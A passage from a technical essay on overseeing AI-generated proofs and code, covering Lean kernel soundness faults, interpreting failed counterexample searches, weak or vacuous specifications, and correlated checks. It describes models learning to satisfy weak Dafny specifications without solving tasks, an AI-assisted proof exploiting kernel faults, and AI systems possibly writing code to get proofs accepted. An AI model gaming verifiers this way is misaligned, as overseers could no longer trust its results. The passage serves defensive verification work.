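But the objection has a gap. Murray and von Neumann proved that L(G) is a kind of algebra called a factor exactly when G is ICC, so if two groups have the same algebra, either both are ICC or neither is. Mengchen reports that Nielsen didn't verify whether the other group is ICC, conceded that OpenAI's lemmas might prove that it is, and considered this irrelevant. It is relevant because if the other group is ICC and the algebras agree, the first group must be ICC too.

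Nielsen's Lean code does not settle the matter either. Lean cannot prove that the same group both is and is not ICC unless the kernel has a fault. If both files are valid, they must describe different groups or use different definitions. Proving Nielsen's objection for the exact group used in OpenAI's final theorem would be the decisive test. According to Mengchen, Nielsen left open whether the lemmas cover every element of that group, which depends on how two parts of the construction fit together.

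Other counterexamples show that the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's turns out to be wrong. Zhou found a different pair of groups with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another explicit pair.

One of the groups in that paper consists of pairs (v, g), where v is a list of four integers and g is a 4 × 4 integer matrix from a family called Sp₄(ℤ). It has property (T), which is a textbook result. The elements (v, I), where I is the identity matrix, commute with each other, but each one with nonzero v has infinitely many conjugates. This is because conjugating (v, I) by a pair that contains the matrix h gives (hv, I), and hv takes infinitely many values as h varies. A group can therefore have a large abelian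 subgroup and still be ICC. The second group has the same matrices but shifts some of the lists by halves, which makes it a different group with the same algebra.

Specialists who have written about the reported counterexample treat the conjecture as false. Zhou, who thanks Cyril Houdayer and Yehuda Shalom for comments, accepts OpenAI's construction as a counterexample. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, also lists the conjecture as disproved. Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point reply to Nielsen.

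The details of OpenAI's stronger result, an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra, have less independent support. Sienicki and Sienicki found only one review of that chapter, whose author judged the construction sound, and Zhou's pair doesn't reproduce the family. Houdayer's narrower version of the conjecture, for higher-rank lattices, also remains open. These are the groups that originally motivated Connes, and Zhou notes that experts already considered the original conjecture too broad.

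### Faults in the kernel

A kernel check can accept an invalid proof if the kernel has a fault. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a fault in the kernel.

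According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true and implies every other statement. Gopinathan reported the fault that day, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The Collatz file had also passed a recent version of nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have Lean's fault, but it had an unrelated one that the file also exploited. Nanoda's developers had fixed that fault a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

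Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean because its authors ported that part of the code from Lean's kernel. A second kernel helps most when its authors write it independently. Even then, an attacker can look for a fault in each kernel and combine the faults, so anyone who relies on several checkers needs to keep them all up to date.

Patrick Hulin had found another fault a week earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026). In September, version 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues that developers had found by having AI systems attack the kernel.

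Ordinary mathematical work is unlikely to trigger such faults by accident. The fault behind the Collatz file could be triggered only by code that sends definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks them first. But an AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted might write such code, so an overseer should check its files as if they came from someone trying to cheat.

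Lean's developers recommend comparator for this purpose. The overseer puts the intended statement in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. It also has a kernel check an exported copy of the proof in a separate process, away from any submitted code that might interfere. This protected users from the fault that Hulin found but not from the one behind the Collatz file, according to the notes for version 4.32.2. Some faults survive the export, and Lean's developers also advise using an external checker such as nanoda.

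Listing the axioms a proof uses can expose problems outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition, and this contradiction was enough to "prove" the theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The list of axioms included an extra one, which showed that the proof relied on Lean's compiler.

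These faults are also a reason to recheck older results. The version of OpenAI's ten proofs that Sienicki and Sienicki examined specifies Lean 4.32.0, which predates both July fixes. Rerunning the files with a current kernel and an up-to-date external checker would remove that doubt. The Jacobian counterexample depends far less on any kernel, because anyone can recalculate its three points by hand and expand its determinant with ordinary algebra software.

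## Judging a search that finds nothing

When a search ends without a counterexample, the overseer has to decide how much more to trust the claim. That depends on the prior probability p that the claim is true and on the search's miss rate m, the share of false claims for which it finds no counterexample.

### Updating on silence

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 claims, half of them false, and the overseer's search has a miss rate of 4%. The search refutes 480 of the 500 false claims and misses the other 20. It finds nothing against the 500 true claims either, provided that someone confirms every reported counterexample. Of the 520 claims that remain, 500 are true, or 96%. In general, the probability that a claim is true after an unsuccessful search is

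p / (p + (1 − p)m).

The result is less reassuring if the claims were doubtful to begin with. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims are true, the same search misses 36 of the 900 false ones. Of the 136 claims that remain, 100 (74%) are true.

| Miss rate | True before the search: 10% | True before the search: 50% | True before the search: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% | 95% |
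| 70% | 14% | 59% | 93% |

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined tests that language models wrote for model-generated code. Even when the models received inputs that trigger the faults and a description of the intended behaviour, their tests missed about 70% or more of the faults.

An unsuccessful search multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/m, whatever the odds were before. People often disagree about p, but they can still agree on this factor. It is 25 for a miss rate m of 4%, but only 2 for a miss rate of 50%.

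### Claims that have already survived testing

A miss rate depends on both the search and the population of claims being searched. The Equational Theories Project shows how much the population matters, because its members know which of their 22 million implications are true. Bolan and colleagues report that about 37% are. The exhaustive search of tables with up to four elements misses 0.7% of the false implications, so 98.8% of the implications for which it finds no counterexample are true.

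But of the 3,198 laws that hold in some structure with more than one element, 16 hold in no table with two, three or four elements. The same search misses every false implication that has one of these 16 laws as its premise, so its failure to find a counterexample is no evidence that such an implication is true.

Earlier testing also changes which false conjectures reach the overseer. If an AI system checks its conjectures on all tables with up to three elements and submits only the survivors, 259,236 of the project's false implications would pass this check, by Le Floch's corrected counts. An overseer who then searches up to four elements would miss 101,375 of these, or 39%, compared with a miss rate of 0.7% without the earlier testing. An overseer who stops at three elements would repeat the system's search and miss all of them.

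The survivors are more likely to be true. In this example, about 97% of the submitted implications are true before the overseer does anything. Combining this 97% with the miss rate of 0.7% would count the evidence from the smaller tables twice. The formula would then give about 0.02% as the share of false claims after the search, when the real share is 1.2%, roughly fifty times as high.

If a claim has a 50% chance of being true and a search that misses 20% of false claims finds no counterexample, the probability that the claim is true rises to 83%. A second search with the same miss rate that also finds nothing raises it to 96% if the two searches' misses are independent, because together they miss only 4% of false claims. If both miss the same claims, the second search adds nothing and the probability stays at 83%. An overseer therefore gains most from a search that differs from the ones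 the AI system has probably run, for example by using another kind of tool or a different generator.

Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, used a different kind of search to check 6,988 AI-written kernels, which are short programs for graphics processors. Each kernel was meant to be a faster version of a reference program and had already passed a test by giving nearly the same output as the reference on random inputs. Their tool, Dirigo, found faults in 600 of the kernels, so at least 8.6% of the passes were wrong.

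One of the faulty kernels was supposed to add 64 numbers, but a loop stopped one step early and it added only 32. The program then applied GELU, a function that is almost zero for clearly negative inputs. With the benchmark's random inputs, the correct and incorrect sums were both always far below zero, so both results were almost zero. In a simulation of 400,000 output values, the two programs never differed by more than 0.0005, and the benchmark allowed differences of up to 0.01. Testing more random inputs of the same kind would have been very unlikely to reveal the error.

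Dirigo instead picks one position in the output and works out a formula for its value in each program. It then has an SMT solver look for an input that makes the two values differ. Of the 226 faults Dirigo found this way, 218 appeared at the first position it checked. It found the other 374 faults while working out the formulas, for example when two threads could access the same memory in the wrong order.

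### How an unsuccessful search can mislead

The smallest counterexample may lie outside the scope. Sometimes the log shows a warning sign, which is that few cases within the scope satisfy the hypotheses. For an implication that starts from the law E1286, a search up to six elements would show that only the one-element table satisfied the hypothesis. Without such a sign, the overseer can only raise the scope or look for a reason why counterexamples would have to be small.

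A log may also record an unfinished search as a pass. An SMT solver can answer "unknown", and a search can run out of time before it has covered its scope. Biberstein and colleagues report these outcomes separately. Besides the 600 faulty kernels, they list 3,341 that matched the reference at every position checked, 1,175 timeouts and 1,872 kernels that Dirigo could not handle. If they had counted every kernel without a reported fault as a pass, nearly half of the 6,388 passes would have been kernels on which Dirigo reached no verdict. The "inconclusive" verdict in *Lean Disprove* prevents the same mistake. If a log has no such label, running times equal to the time limit may be signs of unfinished searches, as may results that don't add up to the number of claims.

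"Matched at every position checked" can mean a match at only five positions, because Dirigo required no more than that. It found one rare fault only at the 1,289th position. It also proved 1,646 kernels correct at every position, but it treated rounded computer arithmetic as exact.

When a random search finds no counterexample, the tool may have discarded almost every input or kept only trivial ones. The number and sizes of the valid tests show whether this happened.

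Sometimes a test never reaches the check that matters. For example, it might compare positions only if the number k occurs in the list, while its generator almost never produces such a list. Canedo describes research on "rotten green tests", which pass although they contain a check that never runs. A coverage report for both the program and the test will show which lines did not run. It is quicker to make the code crash at the line in question. If the test still passes, that line did not run.

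Finally, the search may find nothing because the property is too weak to rule out wrong behaviour. In Canedo's air traffic simulator, an aircraft told to circle a point flew a perfectly shaped pattern 8.5 nautical miles away from it. A set of property-based tests for this manoeuvre passed because they checked only the order of the pattern's legs, not the aircraft's location. One can recognise this problem by checking whether a plainly wrong output satisfies the property.

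### Very large smallest counterexamples

In number theory, the first counterexample can be far beyond the range anyone would think to check. In 1919 George Pólya considered the claim that, for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.

*Sign Changes in Sums of the Liouville Function*, by Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff, traces the searches that found no counterexample. Pólya checked the claim up to about 1,500, Hansraj Gupta up to 20,000 in 1940, and D. H. Lehmer later up to 600,000. In 1958 C. B. Haselgrove proved the claim false without identifying a value of n for which it fails. Two years later R. S. Lehman found one, 906,180,359. Tanaka checked every number up to a billion and established that the smallest is 906,150,257 (*A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum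 of the Liouville Function*, 1980).

Looking at the trend would not have helped. At every point between 100 million and 900 million, the running count of numbers with an odd number of prime factors exceeds the count of those with an even number by at least 1,497, and at one point by 29,736.

A random search could have done better than checking the numbers in order. Tanaka's counts show that the claim fails for roughly 300,000 values of n below a billion, all of them between 906,150,257 and 906,488,079. Ten thousand random values below a billion would therefore include a counterexample about 95% of the time. Lehman had already devised a way to do the calculation for a single n without factorising every smaller number. But the tester would have needed a large enough range, because there are no counterexamples below 900 million.

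Paul Turán studied a related sum, which adds 1/k for each k with an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1/k for each k with an odd number. By 1953 a computer had confirmed that the sum stays positive up to 100,000. Borwein and colleagues needed about two and a half years of processor time to find the first failure, at 72,185,376,951,205.

An even more extreme example is the claim that n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 never share a factor greater than 1. It first fails at

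n = 8,424,432,925,592,889,329,288,197,322,308,900,672,459,420,460,792,433,

or about 8.4 × 10⁵¹. At a billion values per second, checking them in order would take more than 10³⁵ years.

Frenkel and Pelikán (2016), in *On the greatest common divisor of the value of two polynomials*, explain why the number is so large. They begin with a smaller case, n² + 3 and (n + 1)² + 3. A common factor of these two numbers also divides their difference, 2n + 1. It must then divide

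4(n² + 3) − (2n + 1)(2n − 1) = 13,

so the only possible common factor greater than 1 is 13. This happens when 13 divides 2n + 1, which is the case for n = 6, 19, 32 and so on. For n = 6 the two numbers are 39 and 52.

With 17th powers, a 52-digit prime, about 8.9 × 10⁵¹, takes the place of 13. The claim fails for exactly one value in every run of that many consecutive numbers, so random sampling has almost no chance of finding a counterexample either. If a billion random tests passed, the 3/n bound would correctly put the failure rate below 3 in a billion, even though the claim is false.

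But someone who knows the algebra can find the counterexample easily. In *A010034*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, Vardi and Wagon list the first four failures, and the entry includes a short program that calculates the prime from the two polynomials and solves for n. An overseer should therefore ask whether the claim has a structure that a search could exploit, since giving the same search more computing time may be useless.

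### Faults that show on small inputs

Number theory may be a poor guide to software, where there is good evidence that most faults show up on small inputs. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) describes a testing tool for Whiley, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. The tool found several real bugs, although even its "large" setting covers only integers from −3 to 3 and arrays of at most three elements. In the study by Ravi and Coblenz, property-based tests caught most of the mutants they detected within 20 inputs. Huge first counterexamples are rare in mathematics too, and very small tables refute nearly all the false implications in the Equational Theories Project.

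However, some faults survive years of testing. OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, but a security researcher reports in GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* that projects enrolled for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities. It is also hard to estimate how many faults remain. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research showing that, for coverage-guided fuzzing, existing methods considerably underestimated the risk that faults remain.

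A small input can also have the wrong values. The faulty kernel that added 32 numbers instead of 64 would have failed on an input of the usual size if the numbers had been less negative. The choice of inputs also mattered in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), where automatically generated tests showed that 32 (9.6%) of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that had passed handwritten tests were wrong.

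The objection is therefore strongest for new code that nobody has tested. An AI coding system usually runs small tests itself and repairs whatever fails, so the faults left in its code will more often be ones that small tests miss.

### What to report

A report of an unsuccessful search should let readers judge the miss rate. It should identify the exact version of the claim or code, and state the scope and whether the search covered all of it. For a random search, it should describe the generator and give the number and sizes of valid tests and the number of discards. It should give separate counts for timeouts, "unknown" answers and cases the tool could not handle.

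The report should also state whether the search caught planted errors. For a program, these are the mutants described earlier. For a theorem, the tester can drop a hypothesis known to be necessary and check whether the search finds a counterexample to the new statement. Keles and colleagues prefer planted errors to code coverage as a measure of a generator, because higher coverage doesn't always mean finding more bugs. They choose the errors by hand to make sure each one violates the specification. Canedo warns that a tester who picks the errors will overlook the same things as when writing the tests, and uses a program to generate the errors instead. Someone other than the tester could also choose them.

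If a search catches all 20 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind could still be as high as 14%, by the same 95% bound that applies to a run of passed tests. At that miss rate, finding no counterexample would raise the probability that a conjecture is true from 50% to 88%. Errors of other kinds may be much harder to catch.

Suppose someone tests the program that searches a sorted array on 10,000 random lists, with lengths spread evenly from 0 to 10 and entries from 0 to 9. The log might show "10,000 tests, no failures". A proper report would also show that the tool discarded about 7,400 lists because they were not sorted, and that fewer than 300 of the remaining 2,600 had more than two elements. If the report also showed that the tests caught only 14 of 20 planted errors, a reader could estimate the miss rate at 30%. A reader who had given the program a 50% chance of being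 correct would then raise that to 77%.

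## Detecting statements that are true but too weak

A true statement has no counterexample, so searching longer for one can't reveal that a theorem is vacuous, or that a program meets its specification only because the specification is too weak.

AI systems can learn to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The rate of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models satisfied weak specifications without solving the tasks. After Tan removed the weakly specified tasks, a revised training method raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

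To find a weakness, the tester has to search for a wrong output that the specification accepts. With R for the intended relation between inputs and outputs and R′ for the specification, the target is

∃x ∃y (R′(x, y) ∧ ¬R(x, y)).

One output known to be wrong is enough for this if the specification accepts it, so the tester doesn't need a full definition of R.

### Sorting [2, 1]

Suppose a program should sort a list, but its specification requires only that the output be in order. For the input [2, 1], the correct output is [1, 2], but the specification also accepts [], [5] and [1, 1]. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out [] and [5] but not [1, 1]. Even if the entries can only be digits from 0 to 9, 55 outputs meet both conditions, and 54 of them are wrong. Requiring the output to be an ordered rearrangement of the input leaves only [1, 2].

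Testing only one input can make a specification look better than it is. Suppose the third condition instead requires that the input and output contain the same numbers, regardless of how often each occurs. For [2, 1], the specification still accepts only [1, 2]. For [2, 1, 1], however, it accepts both [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2].

A model finder or an SMT solver can look for weak specifications without being given the correct answer, by searching for an input for which the specification accepts two different outputs. If the task has only one correct answer for each input, at least one of those outputs must be wrong. This check doesn't work for tasks with several correct answers, such as returning any position of a number in a list. It also misses a specification that accepts only one output for an input if that output is wrong.

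### Checking that the hypotheses can hold

For a theorem of the form ∀x (H(x) → C(x)), the tester can replace the conclusion with "false" and run an ordinary counterexample search on

∀x (H(x) → false).

A counterexample to this new claim is a case that satisfies all the hypotheses, so the original theorem is not vacuous.

Suppose someone writes the hypothesis "a is less than b" in Lean as a − b < 0, where a and b are natural numbers. No a and b satisfy it, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. A random search would discard every input, which suggests but doesn't prove that the hypothesis can't be satisfied. The tester can then use a prover to try to derive a contradiction from the hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a checker that looks for contradictory hypotheses in Lean statements.

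Another way to expose a contradiction is to try to prove the opposite conclusion from the same hypotheses:

∀x (H(x) → ¬C(x)).

If a theorem and the version with its conclusion negated both have proofs, the hypotheses can never all hold. For example, if a and b are natural numbers, Lean can prove both a < b and a ≥ b from a − b < 0, because its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. This check is convenient when an AI system writes the proofs, since it only requires asking for one more.

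The opposite conclusion is different from the negation of the whole theorem, ∃x (H(x) ∧ ¬C(x)), which is false if the theorem is vacuous. *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes an experiment in which models tried to prove that a program meets its specification and, if they failed, tried to prove the negation. Of 189 programs by Claude Opus 4.6, the model proved 29 correct and none faulty. Another 113 passed their tests, but the model found neither proof in up to 50 attempts at each. A program with a vacuous specification could have been among the 29. Because proof attempts so often fail without settling anything, failing to prove the opposite conclusion is only weak evidence that a theorem is not vacuous, while finding one case that satisfies the hypotheses is conclusive.

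A case that satisfies the hypotheses may still be trivial, like the one-element tables that satisfy every algebraic law. The tester should therefore list some cases that the theorem or program has to cover and check that each one satisfies the hypotheses. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition rejected all the inputs that the program had to handle. Any program could therefore have met the specification on those inputs. Their experiments did not measure how often language models write such preconditions.

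### Wrong outputs and wrong programs

If the tester knows one correct output, changing it slightly usually gives a wrong one, which the specification should reject. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, used this method to build a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. One task is to remove the element at position k from an array, counting from zero. For [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the correct output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The benchmark includes three wrong outputs:

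- [1, 2, 4] is too short.
- [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before the gap.
- [1, 2, 4, 4] changes an element after the gap.

The correct specification has one condition for each of these errors. If a model leaves one out, its specification accepts the corresponding wrong output. When a task has several correct answers, the tester has to check that the changed output isn't also correct.

This method can expose mistakes even in specifications that people wrote as reference answers. Nair and colleagues discuss a task in the CLEVER benchmark that asks for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. Because of a misplaced condition, the reference specification restricts the result only when a = 0. For a = 2 and h = 3 the area is 3, but the specification also accepts 999.

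Nair and colleagues print another reference specification, for adding x and y, that is even weaker. It requires only that there is some number r such that, if the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0. Every program meets this requirement, though they read it as equivalent to the correct specification. If a program returns 999 for 2 + 3, we can choose r = 0. The program doesn't return 0, so the "if" condition is false and the requirement holds. The formula needs "and" in place of "if … then", as did the faulty target for counterexamples described earlier.

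A wrong program can supply wrong outputs for many inputs. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven wrong sorting programs. Their outputs for [2, 1] show how each added condition strengthens the specification.

| Wrong program | Output for [2, 1] | In order | In order, same length | In order, rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first element | [2, 2] | accepted | accepted | rejected |
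| Returns only zeros | [0, 0] | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Returns 0, 1, 2, … | [0, 1] | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Keeps only the first element | [2] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Returns an empty list | [] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Returns the input unchanged | [2, 1] | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Reverses the input | [1, 2] | accepted | accepted | accepted |

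The last program happens to give the correct output here, so this input can't be used to test the specification against it.

To get wrong programs, Bai and colleagues had several language models write specifications for the Verina tasks and another model write programs to exploit them. They kept an output if it met the model-written specification but differed from the reference program's output. This raised the average number of wrong outputs per task from about 13 to 1,114 and cost $59 in model fees.

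### Scores on Verina

Verina tests whether preconditions and postconditions are too strict or too loose. For example, when the task is to remove the element at position k from a five-element array, the valid positions are 0 to 4. A precondition that allows only k < 4 is too strict because it rejects position 4, while one that allows k < 6 is too loose because it accepts position 5. The evaluator first tries to prove that the generated specification agrees with the reference specification. If that fails, it runs the tests, using Plausible where Lean can't decide a case directly, and it can return "unknown".

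When the benchmark appeared in May 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct specifications for 52.3% of the tasks. A year later, Bai and colleagues measured 68.8% for GPT-5.5, or 130 of the 189 tasks. On their expanded set of tests, GPT-5.5 passed 84 tasks (44.4%), so more than a third of the specifications that had seemed correct failed.

The highest score comes from a system that tests and repairs its own specifications. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model split each task description into separate requirements and wrote tests for each one. When a test failed, the model repaired the part of the specification that dealt with that requirement. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%, whereas reviewing its own specifications without tests raised it only to 72.2%. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller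 model, fell from 29.3% to 27.0% when it reviewed its own work, but reached 50.3% with the full method.

These scores are from Verina's original tests, so they can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 44.4%. Stronger models have appeared since. Errors in the testing software can also distort scores. In Nair and colleagues' own runs on Verina, 357 of the 469 recorded failures involved such errors.

### Test cases for Alloy specifications

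An overseer who has no set of tests can ask a language model to write one from the informal requirement. Cunha and Macedo (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025) studied how well this works for Alloy, the system design language introduced earlier. They used 43 requirements from four small teaching examples and thousands of wrong specifications submitted to an online exercise site. For each requirement, GPT-5 wrote positive tests, which a specification should accept, and negative tests, which it should reject. Positive tests catch specifications that are too strong, and negative tests catch those that are too weak.

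One requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses. GPT-5's positive test contained one enrolled person, a student. Its negative test included an enrolled professor who was not a student. The most common wrong specification, that no professor is enrolled in any course, passes both tests. It is too strong because it excludes professors who are also students, which this example permits. It is also too weak because it allows people who are neither professors nor students to enrol. Adding a test for each of these cases would expose the error.

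Cunha and Macedo checked the generated tests against a correct specification that GPT-5 had not seen. With examples in the prompt, 247 of 258 tests (96%) were valid. Without examples, the rate fell to 46%, mostly because of syntax errors. They then ran the tests on the incorrect specifications.

| Positive and negative tests per requirement | Wrong specifications missed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 of each | 38.1% |
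| 2 of each | 17.0% |
| 3 of each | 9.9% |
| 4 of each | 7.5% |
| 5 of each | 6.4% |

The first few tests therefore help the most. Even with five tests of each kind, GPT-5 caught every wrong specification for only five of the 35 requirements in that comparison. For most requirements, two well-chosen tests of each kind would have been enough, but choosing them would have required knowing the wrong specifications in advance.

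These rates include only requirements for which all of GPT-5's tests were valid, and an overseer without the correct specification couldn't tell which requirements those were. Some tests were invalid because GPT-5 misunderstood the requirement. For "A professor cannot teach colleagues", GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had, but it was intended to mean professors who teach a course together. A test based on GPT-5's reading would reject a correct specification.

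### Specifications written from faulty code

A specification is especially likely to miss a mistake if its author has seen the faulty code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs that people had written for 500 programming contest problems. A language model wrote a formal specification from the problem description and the code, without being told whether the code was correct. The verification tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

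A faithful specification should make verification fail for a faulty program. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers but returns the smaller. If the specification requires only that the result be one of the two numbers, it is too weak and the program passes. The program also passes if the specification repeats the code's mistake by requiring the result to be no larger than either number. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of error.

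| Model | Correct programs verified, of 500 | Faulty programs verified, of 903 | Specification too weak | Specification followed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 35 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 33 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 6 | 27 |

With GPT-5.4-mini, more faulty programs than correct ones passed verification, partly because the collection contains more faulty programs. Allowing for that, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only about 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, 2.0 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 6.9 for GPT-5.5. The models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so they might do better in normal use. The split between the two kinds of error is less certain than the totals, because the automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgements.

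A failed verification was not good evidence of a fault either. Even with GPT-5.5, about three quarters of the correct programs failed verification, and each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Testing the specification against known outputs avoids relying on the verifier's result. A specification that accepts a known wrong output is too weak, and one that rejects a known correct output may be repeating the code's mistake.

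### Erdős problem 124

In mathematics, a statement can match its source and still be weaker than the author intended. Erdős problem 124 starts with several different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all bases d is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this minimum exactly, because ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

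In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean on its own. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement before people got excited. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, as believing that the formal statement was faithful to the one on the Erdős problems website, and even slightly stronger. It also quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, and that without this hypothesis the result follows from a known theorem, Brown's criterion.

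The easier version allows the power d⁰ = 1 for each base. For 3, 4 and 7, the available powers in increasing order are

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, …

According to Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries from such a list if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. For any entry N, the powers of one base d that are smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Adding this over all the bases gives at least N − 1, because the sum of 1/(d − 1) is at least 1. So N exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, as the criterion requires.

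The harder version doesn't allow the power 1. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 6 then can't be formed, and the hard part is showing that such exceptions eventually stop. The easier version is true, so a counterexample search on it could find nothing. A search for small exceptions would also have found none, which would have hinted that this version was too weak, because the words "sufficiently large" suggest that Erdős expected some. The hint isn't proof, since a theorem can turn out to be stronger than expected.

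Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalisation, but on Tao's account the omission was already in two of Erdős's papers, so comparing the Lean code with either would not have revealed it. Language models can help with such comparisons, but they raise many false alarms. On a test set that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built from 92 benchmark problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

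### Where knowledge of correct behaviour comes from

A prover can show that hypotheses contradict each other without any information about the theorem's purpose. Every other judgement about weakness needs an independent source of information about correct behaviour, which has to be a reference program, known examples or a person.

A reference program can label any number of outputs. Bai and colleagues' method requires one, along with a correct precondition. A new task may not have a reference program, although a slow and simple one is sometimes easy to write. Ye, Yang and colleagues had a language model write the reference program in their Verina experiment. This takes little effort, but the program and the specification may both be based on the same misreading of the task.

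Known examples can play this role for a mathematical definition. A definition of prime numbers should accept 2 and reject 1. The smallest of the Suzuki groups, one of the families of finite simple groups, has 29,120 elements, so an AI-written definition that gives it any other number is wrong. A definition that gives the right number can still be wrong, since two different simple groups both have 20,160 elements.

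If there are no examples, a person has to judge individual cases, which is usually easier than judging a formula. Someone who can't read Lean can still tell that [1, 1] is the wrong result of sorting [2, 1], and a solver can search for such cases to show them. But the person has to know the right answer, and for a new theorem or a complicated program, perhaps nobody does.

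## Keeping the check independent of the AI system

When nobody knows the right answer, people may use an AI system to supply the specification, the tests or the program to compare against, but these may contain the same mistake as the work they check. Two checks are independent if knowing that one missed an error doesn't make it more likely that the other missed it too.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors and each of two checks misses 100 of them. If the checks are independent, the second misses 10% of the 100 errors that got past the first, so only 10 errors (1%) get past both. But if both checks are based on the same misreading of the task, and this makes them miss the same 80 errors, then at least 80 errors (8%) get past both. Each check still misses 10%, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

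Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checks miss errors with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss an error with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When each check misses 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The 8% above corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78, but even a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the rate for independent checks. An overseer can estimate the joint rate by running both checks on the same planted errors and counting how many get past both.

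### How checks come to share errors

In the earlier task of returning the leftmost position of k in a sorted array, an AI system that overlooks the word "leftmost" may write a program and a specification that both allow any matching position, and a property that only checks whether the array holds k at the returned position. If its test generator never repeats a number within an array, the tests can't expose the mistake either. All four agree, but they don't confirm each other because they share the same misreading. A second model may help, but if it was trained on much of the same text, it may misread the task in the same way.

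A shared library definition can have the same effect. Suppose someone formalises the distance between two natural numbers in Lean as a − b. For a = 2 and b = 5, Lean returns 0, although the distance is 3. A test that calculates the expected distance with the same definition also gets 0, and passes. A calculation outside Lean would expose the error.

A tester who reads the code first may mistake what the program does for what it should do. Specifications can go wrong in the same way, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment on faulty C programs.

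### Programs written separately

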